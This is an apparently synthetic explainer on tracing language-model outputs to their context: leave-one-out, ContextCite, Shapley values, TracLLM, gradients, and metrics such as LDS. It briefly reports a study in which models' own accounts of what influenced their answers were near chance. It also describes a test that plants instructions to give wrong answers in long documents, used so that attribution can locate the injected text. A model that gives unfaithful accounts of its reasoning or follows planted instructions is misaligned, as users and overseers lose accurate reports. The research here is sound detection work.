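# Does tracing a language model's outputs to their inputs make it more grounded and controllable?

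## What does it mean to trace a model's output to its inputs?

In research on language models, attribution means linking part of a model's output to the material that accounts for it. That material may be a phrase in the user's question, a document from a search engine, an earlier line of the model's answer, or text from the model's training. Researchers use attribution to check answers and to find where errors came from. Some also believe that a model able to show what caused each part of its output will stay closer to its sources and be easier to correct. Assessing that view requires separating two meanings of "source", which can refer to a passage that supports a statement or to one that led the model to write it.

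### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From a sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of single steps:

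p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each token in a language model's answer is an output at one step and an input at every later step. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that, because of this double role, the request to "explain the output" contains several distinct questions.

Within one step, the model turns the sequence into a list of numbers, its hidden state h. It then combines h with a stored list W_y for each candidate token y to get a raw score, the logit ℓ_y = h · W_y. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities, and tokens with higher logits are more likely. To measure how much one part of the input influenced the chosen token, we can blank out that part, run the step again, and see how far the token's logit falls. The size of the fall is an attribution score for that part.

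The context is everything the model receives before it answers: the instructions, the question and any documents. The model can also draw on information about the world stored in its weights, the billions of internal numbers adjusted during training. Researchers call this in-weight (or parametric) knowledge. For example, a model can name the capital of Germany without being given a document that states it.

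Knowledge stored in a model's weights goes out of date, and nobody can look it up directly. Many assistants therefore run a search first and paste the results into the context, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The same fact may then be in both a retrieved passage and the weights, and the wording of the answer doesn't show which one it came from. This overlap also makes attribution harder to measure. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) points out that a passage can get a low attribution score either because it is irrelevant or because the weights already held its content.

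### Four properties of a sourced answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the diameter of the Moon, and its search returns five passages. Passage 1, from an encyclopedia, gives the correct diameter, 3,475 kilometres. Passage 2 gives the Moon's distance from the Earth, about 384,400 kilometres. Passage 3, from a web page, gives the diameter as 2,159 kilometres because its author copied the figure in miles and labelled it "kilometres". Passages 4 and 5, on tides and the Apollo landings, don't mention the Moon's size.

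In the best case the assistant answers 3,475 kilometres, cites passage 1, and would have answered differently had passage 1 been different. Four properties then hold together:

- The answer is true: it matches the world.
- The answer is grounded: the sources in the context support it.
- The citation is correct: the cited passage supports the statement next to it.
- The attribution is faithful: naming passage 1 as the cause correctly predicts how the answer changes when someone edits or deletes passage 1.

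The easiest distinction to draw is between a correct citation and a true answer. If the assistant answers 2,159 kilometres and cites passage 3, the citation is correct but the answer is wrong. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) lists this combination among the ways a sourced answer can fail. An answer can also be correct while its citations do not support its claims, as *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes.

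Faithfulness is harder to see. Suppose the figure of 3,475 kilometres for the Moon's diameter comes from the model's weights, and the assistant then cites passage 1 because it happens to agree. The answer is true and grounded, and the citation is correct, but deleting passage 1 would not change the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and they stress that the output is identical to what the model would print if it had used the passage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes such a citation as correct but unfaithful. This matters when the passages and the weights disagree, for example because a drug's recommended dose has changed since training. An operator who updates the passage expects the answer to change, but it may not.

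Any one of the four properties can occur without the other three. If the search misses passage 1 and returns a page about moonlight instead, no passage has the right figure, and each row below has exactly one of the four properties.

| What happens | True | Grounded | Citation correct | Attribution faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives 3,475 km from its weights and credits the passage on tides | yes | no | no | no |
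| It takes 2,159 km from passage 3 but credits the passage on tides | no | yes | no | no |
| It writes 3,745 km by a slip, and a later search attaches an outside page with the same misprint | no | no | yes | no |
| It mistakes the distance in passage 2 for the diameter, answers 384,400 km and credits passage 2 | no | no | no | yes |

The third row is possible only when a citation can point to a page outside the context. If citations point only to passages in the context, a correct citation implies that the statement is grounded. But some systems add their evidence after writing the answer, and Wallat and colleagues observe that such citations are unfaithful by design, since the cited page had no part in producing the answer.

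People who want causal attribution care most about the fourth row, even though it looks like a plain failure. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues), which presents a method for finding which parts of the context led to a given statement, uses a misread passage to explain why finding causes is useful. A search for passages that support "384,400 kilometres across" might find nothing, while a search for the cause finds the sentence that the model misread. If the answer came from the model's weights, a faithful attribution credits no passage.

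Researchers use "faithful" in different ways. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the passage both influenced the statement and supports it, which would exclude the fourth row. The narrower sense, which requires only that a trace predict what happens under a change, is more useful for testing whether faithfulness improves grounding, because requiring support builds part of the answer into the definition.

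### Support and cause

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the names that later work has kept for the two senses of "source". Two research communities had been using "attribution" differently. One used it for generating citations, which the paper calls corroborative attribution, and the other for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, which the paper calls contributive attribution. The paper defines both in the same way. An evaluator v takes a statement z and a source s and returns a number, and the attributions are all the pairs (z, s) for which v(z, s) reaches a chosen cutoff.

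For corroborative attribution, the evaluator compares the content of the statement with that of the source, and returns 1 if the source corroborates the statement and 0 otherwise. "Corroborates" may mean that the source contains the same words, that the statement is a fair paraphrase of the source, or that the statement follows from it. The result does not depend on which model wrote the statement.

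For contributive attribution, the evaluator depends on the model and uses a counterfactual. Worledge and colleagues first define it for training data, asking what would change if the model had been trained without source s. One version measures the change in the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the original answer. Another compares the meaning of the new answer with that of the original. In their example, a model gives the Moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If it would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers" without s, then s contributed, because the claim has changed. If it would answer "3,475,000 meters", s did not contribute, because the claim is the same in different units.

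An appendix extends the idea to the context, where the question is what the output would have been without the source. Testing this takes far less compute, because it only requires rerunning the model, not retraining it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adopted this version.

The framework of Worledge and colleagues builds on an earlier standard for corroborative attribution. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call a statement s "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P stands for the passages that the system provides.

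Most of the work is in specifying the statement s. In the paper's example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence until it is rewritten to stand alone, as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The passage gives his birth date (February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) but not his age. The statement still counts as supported because a listener can work out his age from the two dates.

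In their study, raters first judged whether they understood the reply without seeing the source, so that they could not use it to fill gaps in the wording. Then they saw the source and judged whether it supported everything in the reply. A reply failed if even one detail was unsupported.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from their test and leave source quality to other measures. "According to passage 3, the Moon is 2,159 kilometres across" therefore passes, even though the figure is wrong. The post-rationalized answer that cites passage 1 also passes, because the test measures only grounding. It does not check how the model produced the answer, so it cannot measure faithfulness.

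A reader who wants to rely on a figure needs a source that supports it, while an engineer who wants to know where 384,400 came from needs to find what caused the model to produce it. Worledge and colleagues think debugging requires both kinds of attribution, because methods that trace influence to training data sometimes flag texts unrelated to the subject of the answer, and removing those texts may not change the answer's meaning.

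### The thesis as three claims

The case for tracing outputs to inputs rests on a hope about what follows from knowing the cause. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *GenerationPrograms*, write that without contributive attributions models remain hard to interpret, and that this hinders fine-grained control and trust. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, complains that when a system produces an output, people lack reliable tools to see what caused it or how to correct it. Adebayo heads Guide Labs, a company that builds models meant to supply such tools, among them Steerling-8B, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Put as a chain, the thesis has three links:

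1. Attributions can be made faithful.
2. Faithful attribution makes a model's outputs better grounded.
3. Faithful attribution lets people predict and correct what the model does.

Faithfulness is the most directly testable of these, because an attribution amounts to a forecast. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from Guide Labs, state the requirement as an inequality. Let Δℓ be the change in a token's logit that one observes after an intervention, such as masking a token of the input, and let Δ̂ℓ be the change that the attribution implied beforehand. The two must agree to within a tolerance ξ:

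|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

They also require that training has prepared the model for the intervention. A model trained without blanked-out text may react oddly to a blank, and the measured change would then reflect that reaction rather than the role of the missing words.

Forecasts would support this link if they held up on removals that nobody used to compute the scores, including cases where the weights also contain the answer. Forecasts no better than guessing would count against it. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this sort on models' own statements about what they relied on. They gave a model a question with information suggesting an answer, then withheld the information and sampled four more answers. The information counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once in four tries without it. A model lost marks both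 for failing to mention an influence and for claiming one that was absent. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing scores 0.50. Because the test covered only models' own statements, it leaves open whether an outside method or a differently built model would do better.

A faithful description of how an answer arose can make answers more grounded only if someone or something acts on it. A program might delete the passages that contributed nothing and ask again, or developers might reward the model in training for relying on passages that support what it writes. An experiment could test whether this works by giving a model the same questions and passages with and without attribution, then applying the "According to P" test to the answers. If more statements pass with attribution, and the gain disappears when scrambled attributions replace the real ones, then faithful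 attribution improves grounding.

The evidence would be weaker if support rose only because the answers got shorter, or if a plain instruction to keep to the passages worked as well. Better citations alone would not count, since the assistant could attach them to the same sentences as before. Accuracy also needs to be measured separately, because an assistant that keeps closer to its passages will also keep closer to passage 3, even if that passage is wrong.

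Attribution improves control if it lets a person do something they could not do without it. An operator who is shown that "384,400 kilometres" came from passage 2 should be able to predict roughly what will happen if that passage is removed, and then get a better answer by removing or rewording it. Madsen and colleagues want operators to have the same kind of control inside the model. They link human-readable topics, which they call concepts, to directions in the model's internal state, so that an operator can find the concept behind a bad output and weaken it while the model runs.

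An edit chosen using attribution would succeed if it made the intended change, left unrelated answers as they were, and worked better than an edit chosen without attribution, such as a reworded prompt. Evidence against the link between attribution and control would be edits that fail to make the intended change, edits that damage other behaviour, or accurate attributions that still lead people to the wrong repair. Nguyen describes how accurate attributions could do this. An engineer investigates an invented fact in a summary and finds that the scores fall mostly on the words the model had just written, which suggests changing how the model generates text. Scores limited to the source document measure something different, and may suggest fixing a particular span of that document.

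## How can the causes of a finished answer be measured?

Post-hoc attribution begins with an answer that a model has already written. An investigator keeps the answer fixed, changes the context, and measures how likely the model is to produce the same answer. Scoring the whole answer takes only one run of the model for each context, because the tokens don't have to be generated one at a time. Methods differ in how they change the context and in how they turn the results into an attribution score for each source (a sentence, passage or document that can receive credit).

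### Deleting one source at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out: delete one source, score the answer again, restore the source and move on to the next. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of source sᵢ as

score(sᵢ) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

Here R is the response, Q the question and C the full context. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that deleting the source halves the probability of the response, and a score of 0 means that deleting it leaves that probability unchanged. A negative score means the response is more likely without the source.

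Leave-one-out takes n + 1 runs for n sources, one with the full context and one for each deletion. An article of 98 sentences needs 99 runs, each over nearly the whole article. AttriBoT is a set of shortcuts for getting almost the same scores with less computing.

One shortcut is to store and reuse the model's internal results for the text before the deleted sentence. Those results stay the same because a language model processes text from left to right. Reusing them saves about half the arithmetic in theory, and made the process 1.6 times faster in practice.

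AttriBoT can also delete whole paragraphs before it tests any sentences. Given ten paragraphs, it might keep the two whose removal hurts the answer most, join them into a shorter context, and delete sentences only from those. This works if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the two had a correlation of 0.97.

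Running the deletions on a smaller model of the same family further reduces computation. The large model writes the answer and the small one scores it. On HotpotQA, scores from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from the 1-billion-parameter model.

Combined, the shortcuts were at best more than 300 times faster than full leave-one-out, and 30 times faster than generating the answer. Liu and colleagues judged accuracy by whether the shortcuts found the sources with unusually high leave-one-out scores, so AttriBoT also misses any influential source that leave-one-out misses.

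In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the same scores by gradually reducing the attention that the model gives to each source. Each source has a weight between 0, which keeps it, and 1, which removes it, and the log-probability of the answer is a smooth function of these weights. The function's slope at the full context gives a first estimate for every source at once, and they use a set of random weights to correct for its curvature.

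If those corrections shrink quickly enough, a condition Liaw and colleagues call stability, the number of runs depends on the desired accuracy, not the number of sources. For an error of ε, it grows as √log(1/ε) / ε. They also proved that no method with the same kind of access to the model can improve on that rate. They tested the method only as a proof of concept, with a 1-billion-parameter model and twelve passages, and note that plain leave-one-out may be faster at that size.

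### Fitting a simple formula to random deletions

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes many sources at once. It then fits a formula that predicts how the answer's probability depends on which sources are present:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences, and choose a statement from the answer.
2. Draw a random list v of d zeros and ones, and delete every source that has a zero. Each source has an even chance of staying.
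3. Run the model on what remains and record f(v), the probability of the original statement. The earlier words of the answer stay in place.
4. Convert the probability to log-odds, g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))].
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 32 times.
6. Find the constant b and the weights w₁ to w_d for which b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d·v_d comes closest to the recorded values of g(v).
7. Use each weight wᵢ as the attribution score of source i.

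The paper calls the values from step 4 "logit-scaled" probabilities, which differ from the raw token scores also called logits. Converting probabilities to log-odds helps because log-odds can take any value, as a sum of weights can, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

Step 6 needs a further assumption, because 32 measurements cannot fix 98 separate weights. ContextCite uses a form of regression known as the lasso, which chooses the weights that minimise

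Σⱼ [g(vⱼ) − b − w · vⱼ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The first part penalises prediction errors, the second penalises large weights, and λ sets the balance between them. The lasso sets most weights to exactly zero, so it works well if only a few sources matter.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by counting the sources whose individual removal changed a statement's probability at least twofold. In 95% of cases, there were at most 11 such sources for news summaries and 6 for answers drawn from Wikipedia pages. According to statistical theory, when k of the d sources matter, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to k log d, so a much longer context needs only slightly more ablations. However, because the researchers removed sources one at a time, their count misses any source whose content another source repeats.

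In the paper's main example, a user gives the model Llama-3-8B a Wikipedia article on the climate of Antarctica and asks about the weather there in January. The article has 98 sentences, and ContextCite uses 32 ablations. The two largest weights, 58.1 and 33.9, belong to a sentence about McMurdo Station and a sentence about the Antarctic Peninsula. The next largest is 3.06.

A weight of 58.1 means that including the sentence raises the log-odds of the answer by an estimated 58.1, which multiplies the odds by more than 10²⁵. Figures this large are normal for long statements, because a statement's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Under the formula, removing both sentences should lower the log-odds by 58.1 + 33.9 = 92.0. The measured values fell into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing the two sentences, and removing both lowered the log-odds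 by close to 92.0.

The Antarctic answer also contains a mistake. It gives McMurdo's temperature range in January as −26 °C to −3 °C, but in the article −26 °C is the mean for August and −3 °C the mean for January. ContextCite still correctly gives the article's McMurdo sentence a high score, because the answer's figures came from that sentence.

The fit is not always this good. For 16 randomly chosen answers to questions about Wikipedia pages, the correlation between predicted and measured values ranged from 0.37 to 0.96, even with 256 ablations. For 16 news summaries, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few ablations to test the formula on each answer before trusting its weights.

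Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", the word "he" refers to Charlie. If an ablation removes the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead, so the measured change reflects both the new meaning and the missing fact.

ContextCite chooses its deletions without using earlier results. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results so far to choose the next deletion. After each run, the program updates its estimate of each source's weight and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then draws a plausible set of weights at random and keeps the sources with positive weights for the next run, so promising and uncertain sources get more tests.

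With 40 runs per answer on HotpotQA, removing the source this method ranked highest lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.52, compared with 0.43 for ContextCite's top source and 0.02 for a randomly chosen one. On news summaries, the method did about as well as SHAP, a standard tool for estimating Shapley values. Pan and colleagues expect the older methods to do as well or better when many runs are available.

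### When two passages state the same fact

Suppose a search for the Moon's diameter returns two passages that both give 3,475 kilometres. The model gives that answer with probability 0.95 if it sees either passage or both. If it sees neither, it relies on knowledge stored in its weights and gives the answer with probability 0.10.

Measured in plain probability, each passage's leave-one-out score is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. The score is accurate as a forecast, since deleting either passage alone leaves the probability unchanged. But the passages matter together, because deleting both lowers the probability by 0.85.

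Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit by considering every combination of sources. If v(S) is the probability of the answer when the context contains only the set of sources S, the Shapley value of source i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out source i. An equivalent description is easier to picture. Add the sources to an empty context one by one in a random order, note how much the probability rises when source i arrives, and average the rise over all possible orders.

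The two passages can be added in only two orders. Whichever is added first raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.95, and the other then adds nothing. Each passage contributes 0.85 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.425. The two values add up to 0.85, the full difference between having both passages and having neither. But 0.425 is not the effect of any deletion, because removing one passage leaves the probability unchanged and removing both lowers it by 0.85.

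The opposite problem arises when an answer depends on two passages together. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that must decide whether Alice is taller than Charlie, when one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. Suppose the answer's probability is again 0.95 with both passages and 0.10 otherwise. The table below compares the methods in this case. Its third row is for a method that supplies each passage alone and measures how far the probability rises above its level with no context.

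| | Either passage is enough | The answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither, one, both | 0.10, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.95 |
| Leave-one-out score of each passage | 0 | 0.85 |
| Score of each passage alone | 0.85 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each passage | 0.425 | 0.425 |

The Shapley value is the same in both columns, although deleting one passage has no effect in the first and removes the whole benefit in the second. Leave-one-out is the better method for predicting the effect of deleting a particular passage. Shapley values are safer for finding every passage that contributed to the answer, because they detect both duplicates and passages that work only in combination.

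ContextCite makes a similar compromise. In the duplicate case, fitting its formula to an even mix of all four combinations, with no penalty on large weights, would give each passage a weight of 2.57 in log-odds. The fitted formula predicts a probability of 0.99 with both passages, 0.84 with one and 0.29 with neither, while the true values are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. The weights correctly show that both passages are relevant, but the formula wrongly predicts that removing one would lower the probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their method may fail in this way when many sources contain the same information.

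AttriBoT's paragraph shortcut has the same problem. If both copies of the fact are in one paragraph, deleting the paragraph has a large effect, but the leave-one-out scores of its sentences add up to zero.

Exact Shapley values are rarely practical because n sources form 2ⁿ combinations, so 98 sentences would require about 3 × 10²⁹ runs. Programs usually sample a few random orders instead, which takes about n runs per order. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which presents a system for discarding unneeded passages, compares Shapley values with leave-one-out scores. Shapley values were more accurate, but leave-one-out was a reasonable choice when computing power was limited.

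*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values quickly by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. For every token in the context, it stores a numerical summary of the words before that token. To trace a token of the answer, it finds the places in the context where the preceding words are most similar to those before the answer token, and predicts the token that came next in those places. Computing Shapley values for this kind of predictor takes at most about N² steps for N context tokens.

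The values are exact for the lookup, but they describe the language model only as far as the lookup imitates it. A context token can receive positive credit only if it is identical to the token in the answer. If the model rewords a passage or converts miles to kilometres, the passage gets no credit for the changed words.

### Searching a long context

TracLLM finds the few sources behind an answer when the context contains hundreds. It divides the context into groups, scores each group as a single source, and keeps the K groups with the highest scores. It then splits each of those in half and repeats the process until each remaining group is a single source. With Shapley scoring and e random orders, the number of runs for n sources grows in proportion to K × e × log n, compared with e × n for ordinary sampling.

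Wang and colleagues proved that the search always finds the responsible sources in two idealised cases: when the answer appears only if all of them are present, and when any one of them is enough to produce it. In both cases, K must be at least as large as the number of responsible sources.

TracLLM makes its scores more sensitive in two ways. First, it averages only the largest rises in probability across random orders, for example the top 20%. If five passages repeat the same fact, each comes before the other four in a fifth of the orders. An ordinary Shapley value therefore gives each passage a fifth of the credit, while the average of the top 20% gives each the full amount, so the scores no longer add up to the total effect. Second, TracLLM scores each source by several methods and keeps the highest score.

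To test the methods against a known cause, Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places in long documents. They split the documents into 100-word passages and measured precision, the share of the top-ranked passages that contained the instruction. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on documents that averaged about 11,000 words:

| Method | Precision | Computing time (seconds) |
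|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 |
| Shapley, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 455.9 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 410.7 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 |

As the Moon example suggests, leave-one-out did badly because four copies of the instruction remained after each deletion. Supplying each passage alone matched TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time, partly because each run reads 100 words rather than the whole document. The test suits this method because each copy of the instruction can produce the wrong answer by itself. The method would fail on the question about Alice and Charlie, which TracLLM with Shapley scoring can handle.

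### Reading gradients and attention

Another group of methods uses the numbers that a model computes internally. A gradient measures how fast an output, such as a token's logit, changes when the input changes slightly. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient for every input token. A program can score a passage by adding up the sizes of its tokens' gradients.

A gradient describes only very small changes, whereas deleting a passage is a large one. The duplicate passages show the difference. Let a and b be the strengths of the two passages, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully present, and let the probability of the answer be

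F(a, b) = 0.10 + 0.85 (a + b − ab)

This formula gives 0.10 with neither passage and 0.95 with either or both. The gradient with respect to a is 0.85 (1 − b), which is 0 when the other passage is fully present. Both passages therefore have a gradient score of 0 at the full context, the same score they get from leave-one-out.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this by measuring the gradient along a path. The path begins at a baseline, an input that stands for missing information, and ends at the real input. For a language model, the input x is the list of numbers that represents the tokens, and the baseline x′ might be all zeros or a row of padding tokens. The score of input i is

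IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

As α rises from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to the real text. The integral averages the gradient over this path, and multiplying by xᵢ − x′ᵢ turns the average into a total change. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the whole difference in output between the real input and the baseline. In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at perhaps 20 to 300 points along the path.

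In the example, both strengths rise together from 0 to 1. When both equal α, the gradient is 0.85 (1 − α), which averages 0.425 over the path, the same as the Shapley value. In a real language model, points in the middle of the path are blends of words and baseline that no text would produce, and training may not have prepared the model for them. The scores also depend on the baseline, because it defines what counts as missing.

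Attribution methods can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP, Integrated Gradients and simpler scores with the measured effects of changing a model's internal features. A separate program extracts these features from the model's internal state, so the study doesn't directly test attribution to passages. The methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but they agreed poorly with the measured effects.

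Reading attention weights takes even less computation. At each layer, a language model updates its representation of a token by taking a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it, and the attention weights set how much each contributes. A program can score a passage by adding up the attention weights from the answer's tokens to the passage's tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this method performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. A large attention weight shows that information could flow from a passage, but not that the information changed the answer.

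*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Mądry, 2025) presents AT2, which uses ablations to learn how much weight to give each part of the attention mechanism. It can then estimate what influenced a new answer from the attention weights, without further ablations.

MIRAGE, which Qi, Sarti and colleagues presented in 2024, combines a comparison of outputs with gradients. It computes the probabilities for each token of the answer with and without the retrieved documents, and selects the tokens whose probabilities change most. For each selected token, it finds the token that would have been most likely without the documents. It then uses gradients to find the words in the documents that shifted the model from that token towards the selected one. A passage can receive credit only for the parts of the answer that depended on the documents, which may include names and dates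 but not common connecting words.

### What the methods cost

The table shows roughly how many runs each method needs for one answer. The last column uses the 98-sentence Antarctic article as an example.

| Method | What sets the number of runs | Runs for 98 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | one run for any number of sources | 1 |
| Gradient | one run forward and one backward | 1 of each |
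| ContextCite | chosen by the user | 32 or more |
| Integrated Gradients | number of points on the path | 20 to 300, forward and backward |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 99 |
| TracLLM with Shapley scoring | K × e × log n | about 480 (K = 5, 10 orders) |
| Sampled Shapley values | e × n | about 980 (10 orders) |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | about 3 × 10²⁹ |

Runs also vary in how much compute they need. AttriBoT saves much of its time by using a smaller model, and short contexts take less compute to process than long ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that ContextCite with 32 ablations takes 32 times as much compute as generating the original answer. The ablations can run in parallel, and once they are done, tracing another statement from the same answer takes very little extra compute.

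The methods that use the least compute also require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet rarely provide. Ablation methods need only the probabilities of the answer's tokens. TracLLM can work without those probabilities by comparing the wording of a new answer with that of the original.

### Testing the scores against further deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed testing attributions with two measures, both of which use the answer's probability. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k sources with the highest scores and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls:

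Top-k drop = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the top k sources)

A larger drop means the method found sources with more influence. The measure covers only the top of the ranking, so a method can do well while scoring everything else inaccurately.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method's scores for sources predict the effect of deleting random sets of them. For each deletion, the prediction is the sum of the remaining sources' scores, and running the model without the deleted sources gives the actual probability of the answer. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. It is 1 if the method ranks the deletions correctly and around 0 if its predictions are no better than chance.

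Because the LDS compares only rankings, it can be high when the predicted amounts are wrong. For the two Moon passages, with their Shapley values of 0.425, testing each of the four combinations once gives an LDS of 0.82, although the scores wrongly predict that deleting one passage will halve the benefit. The top-1 drop is 0 for every method, because deleting either passage alone has no effect. The top-2 drop is also the same for every method, at log(0.95 / 0.10), or about 2.25. A good result on either measure therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of what deleting a particular passage will do, which an operator needs before deleting it.

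Trinh and colleagues used both measures to compare four methods on three models and three sets of tasks. These are their results for HotpotQA:

| Model | Method | Top-1 drop | Top-5 drop | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | ContextCite | 41.66 | 86.78 | 0.87 |
| | AttriBoT | 23.29 | 31.75 | 0.76 |
| | TracLLM | 22.32 | 32.56 | 0.71 |
| | TokenShapley | 0.88 | 4.13 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 3 8B | ContextCite | 45.20 | 92.24 | 0.87 |
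| | AttriBoT | 92.24 | 126.38 | 0.85 |
| | TracLLM | 88.65 | 125.51 | 0.81 |
| | TokenShapley | 3.47 | 16.72 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 3 32B | ContextCite | 26.51 | 40.06 | 0.77 |
| | AttriBoT | 27.02 | 38.16 | 0.75 |
| | TracLLM | 25.79 | 38.50 | 0.73 |
| | TokenShapley | 1.24 | 5.45 | 0.11 |

ContextCite had the highest LDS in all nine combinations of model and task. On the two Qwen models, AttriBoT had the largest top-1 drop every time. Trinh and colleagues point out that each measure favours methods built like it. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, which ranks sources by the effect of removing each one, and the top-1 drop measures that effect for the top-ranked source. ContextCite fits a sum of weights to the effects of random deletions, and the LDS tests how well a sum of scores predicts such effects.

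On LLaMA, the top-1 drop was 41.66 for ContextCite and 23.29 for AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on this measure, because it tries every single deletion and finds the most damaging one. AttriBoT's approximations may have missed the most important source, or the methods may have run under different conditions. Until someone explains the gap, these results are weak evidence that ContextCite finds better sources than leave-one-out.

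TokenShapley's low scores show how much the choice of measure matters. Xiao and colleagues tested it on QuoteSum, a dataset in which people had marked the passage behind each short answer. With a Llama model, it chose the right passage 92.5% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a method based on the similarity of internal states. These human labels record which passage supports an answer, whereas the top-k drop and the LDS measure how much the sources influenced it. Xiao and colleagues also measured log-probability drops on news summaries, where ContextCite with 64 ablations did better than TokenShapley, with a drop of 1.38 against 1.01.

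Both of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' measures also check deletion-based scores by deleting more text, so they cannot show when a supporting passage scores near zero only because the model's weights already hold its content.

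## What question does an attribution score answer?

Most methods for scoring passages keep the model's answer fixed and assign credit only to the context. But each token a language model generates depends on the tokens it has already generated as well as the prompt. An attribution score therefore depends on whether those earlier tokens can receive credit, and on several other choices that papers often leave unstated.

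Nguyen, a researcher at Guide Labs, illustrates this with a translation. A user asks a model to translate "The dog is black" into French, and it writes "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict that an adjective comes next. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black", which explains why the adjective is "noir". Both results come from the same model, sentence and method (Integrated Gradients), and both can be accurate.

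### Five choices behind a score

Nguyen calls the full set of choices an attribution contract. It has five parts, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- **Score:** the number that the method explains, such as a token's logit, its probability or its log-probability.
- **Conditioning:** what stays fixed. A fixed token remains in the input at its real value, but the method never alters it and gives it no credit.
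- **Output:** the token, sentence or whole answer to explain.
- **Process:** how the model generates text. Most models write one token at a time, while diffusion models refine a whole sequence over many rounds.
- **Eligible features:** the parts of the input that can receive credit.

Changing these choices gives three different questions about the translation:

| Question | Output | Kept fixed | Can receive credit |
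|---|---|---|---|
| Which earlier words made "noir" likely? | "noir" | nothing | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Given "Le chien est", which prompt words made "noir" likely? | "noir" | "Le chien est" | the prompt |
| Which prompt words made the translation likely? | "Le chien est noir" | the translation | the prompt |

Two attribution methods can give different scores without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. ContextCite explains a stretch of output and attributes it only to the context. The software toolkits Inseq and Captum usually explain a single token and can also attribute it to the words generated before it.

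Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that the prompt did not matter because the model's own words received most of the credit. For example, the engineer who found an invented fact in a summary should not rule out the source document as a cause without first checking scores that assign credit only to the document, with the earlier part of the summary held fixed.

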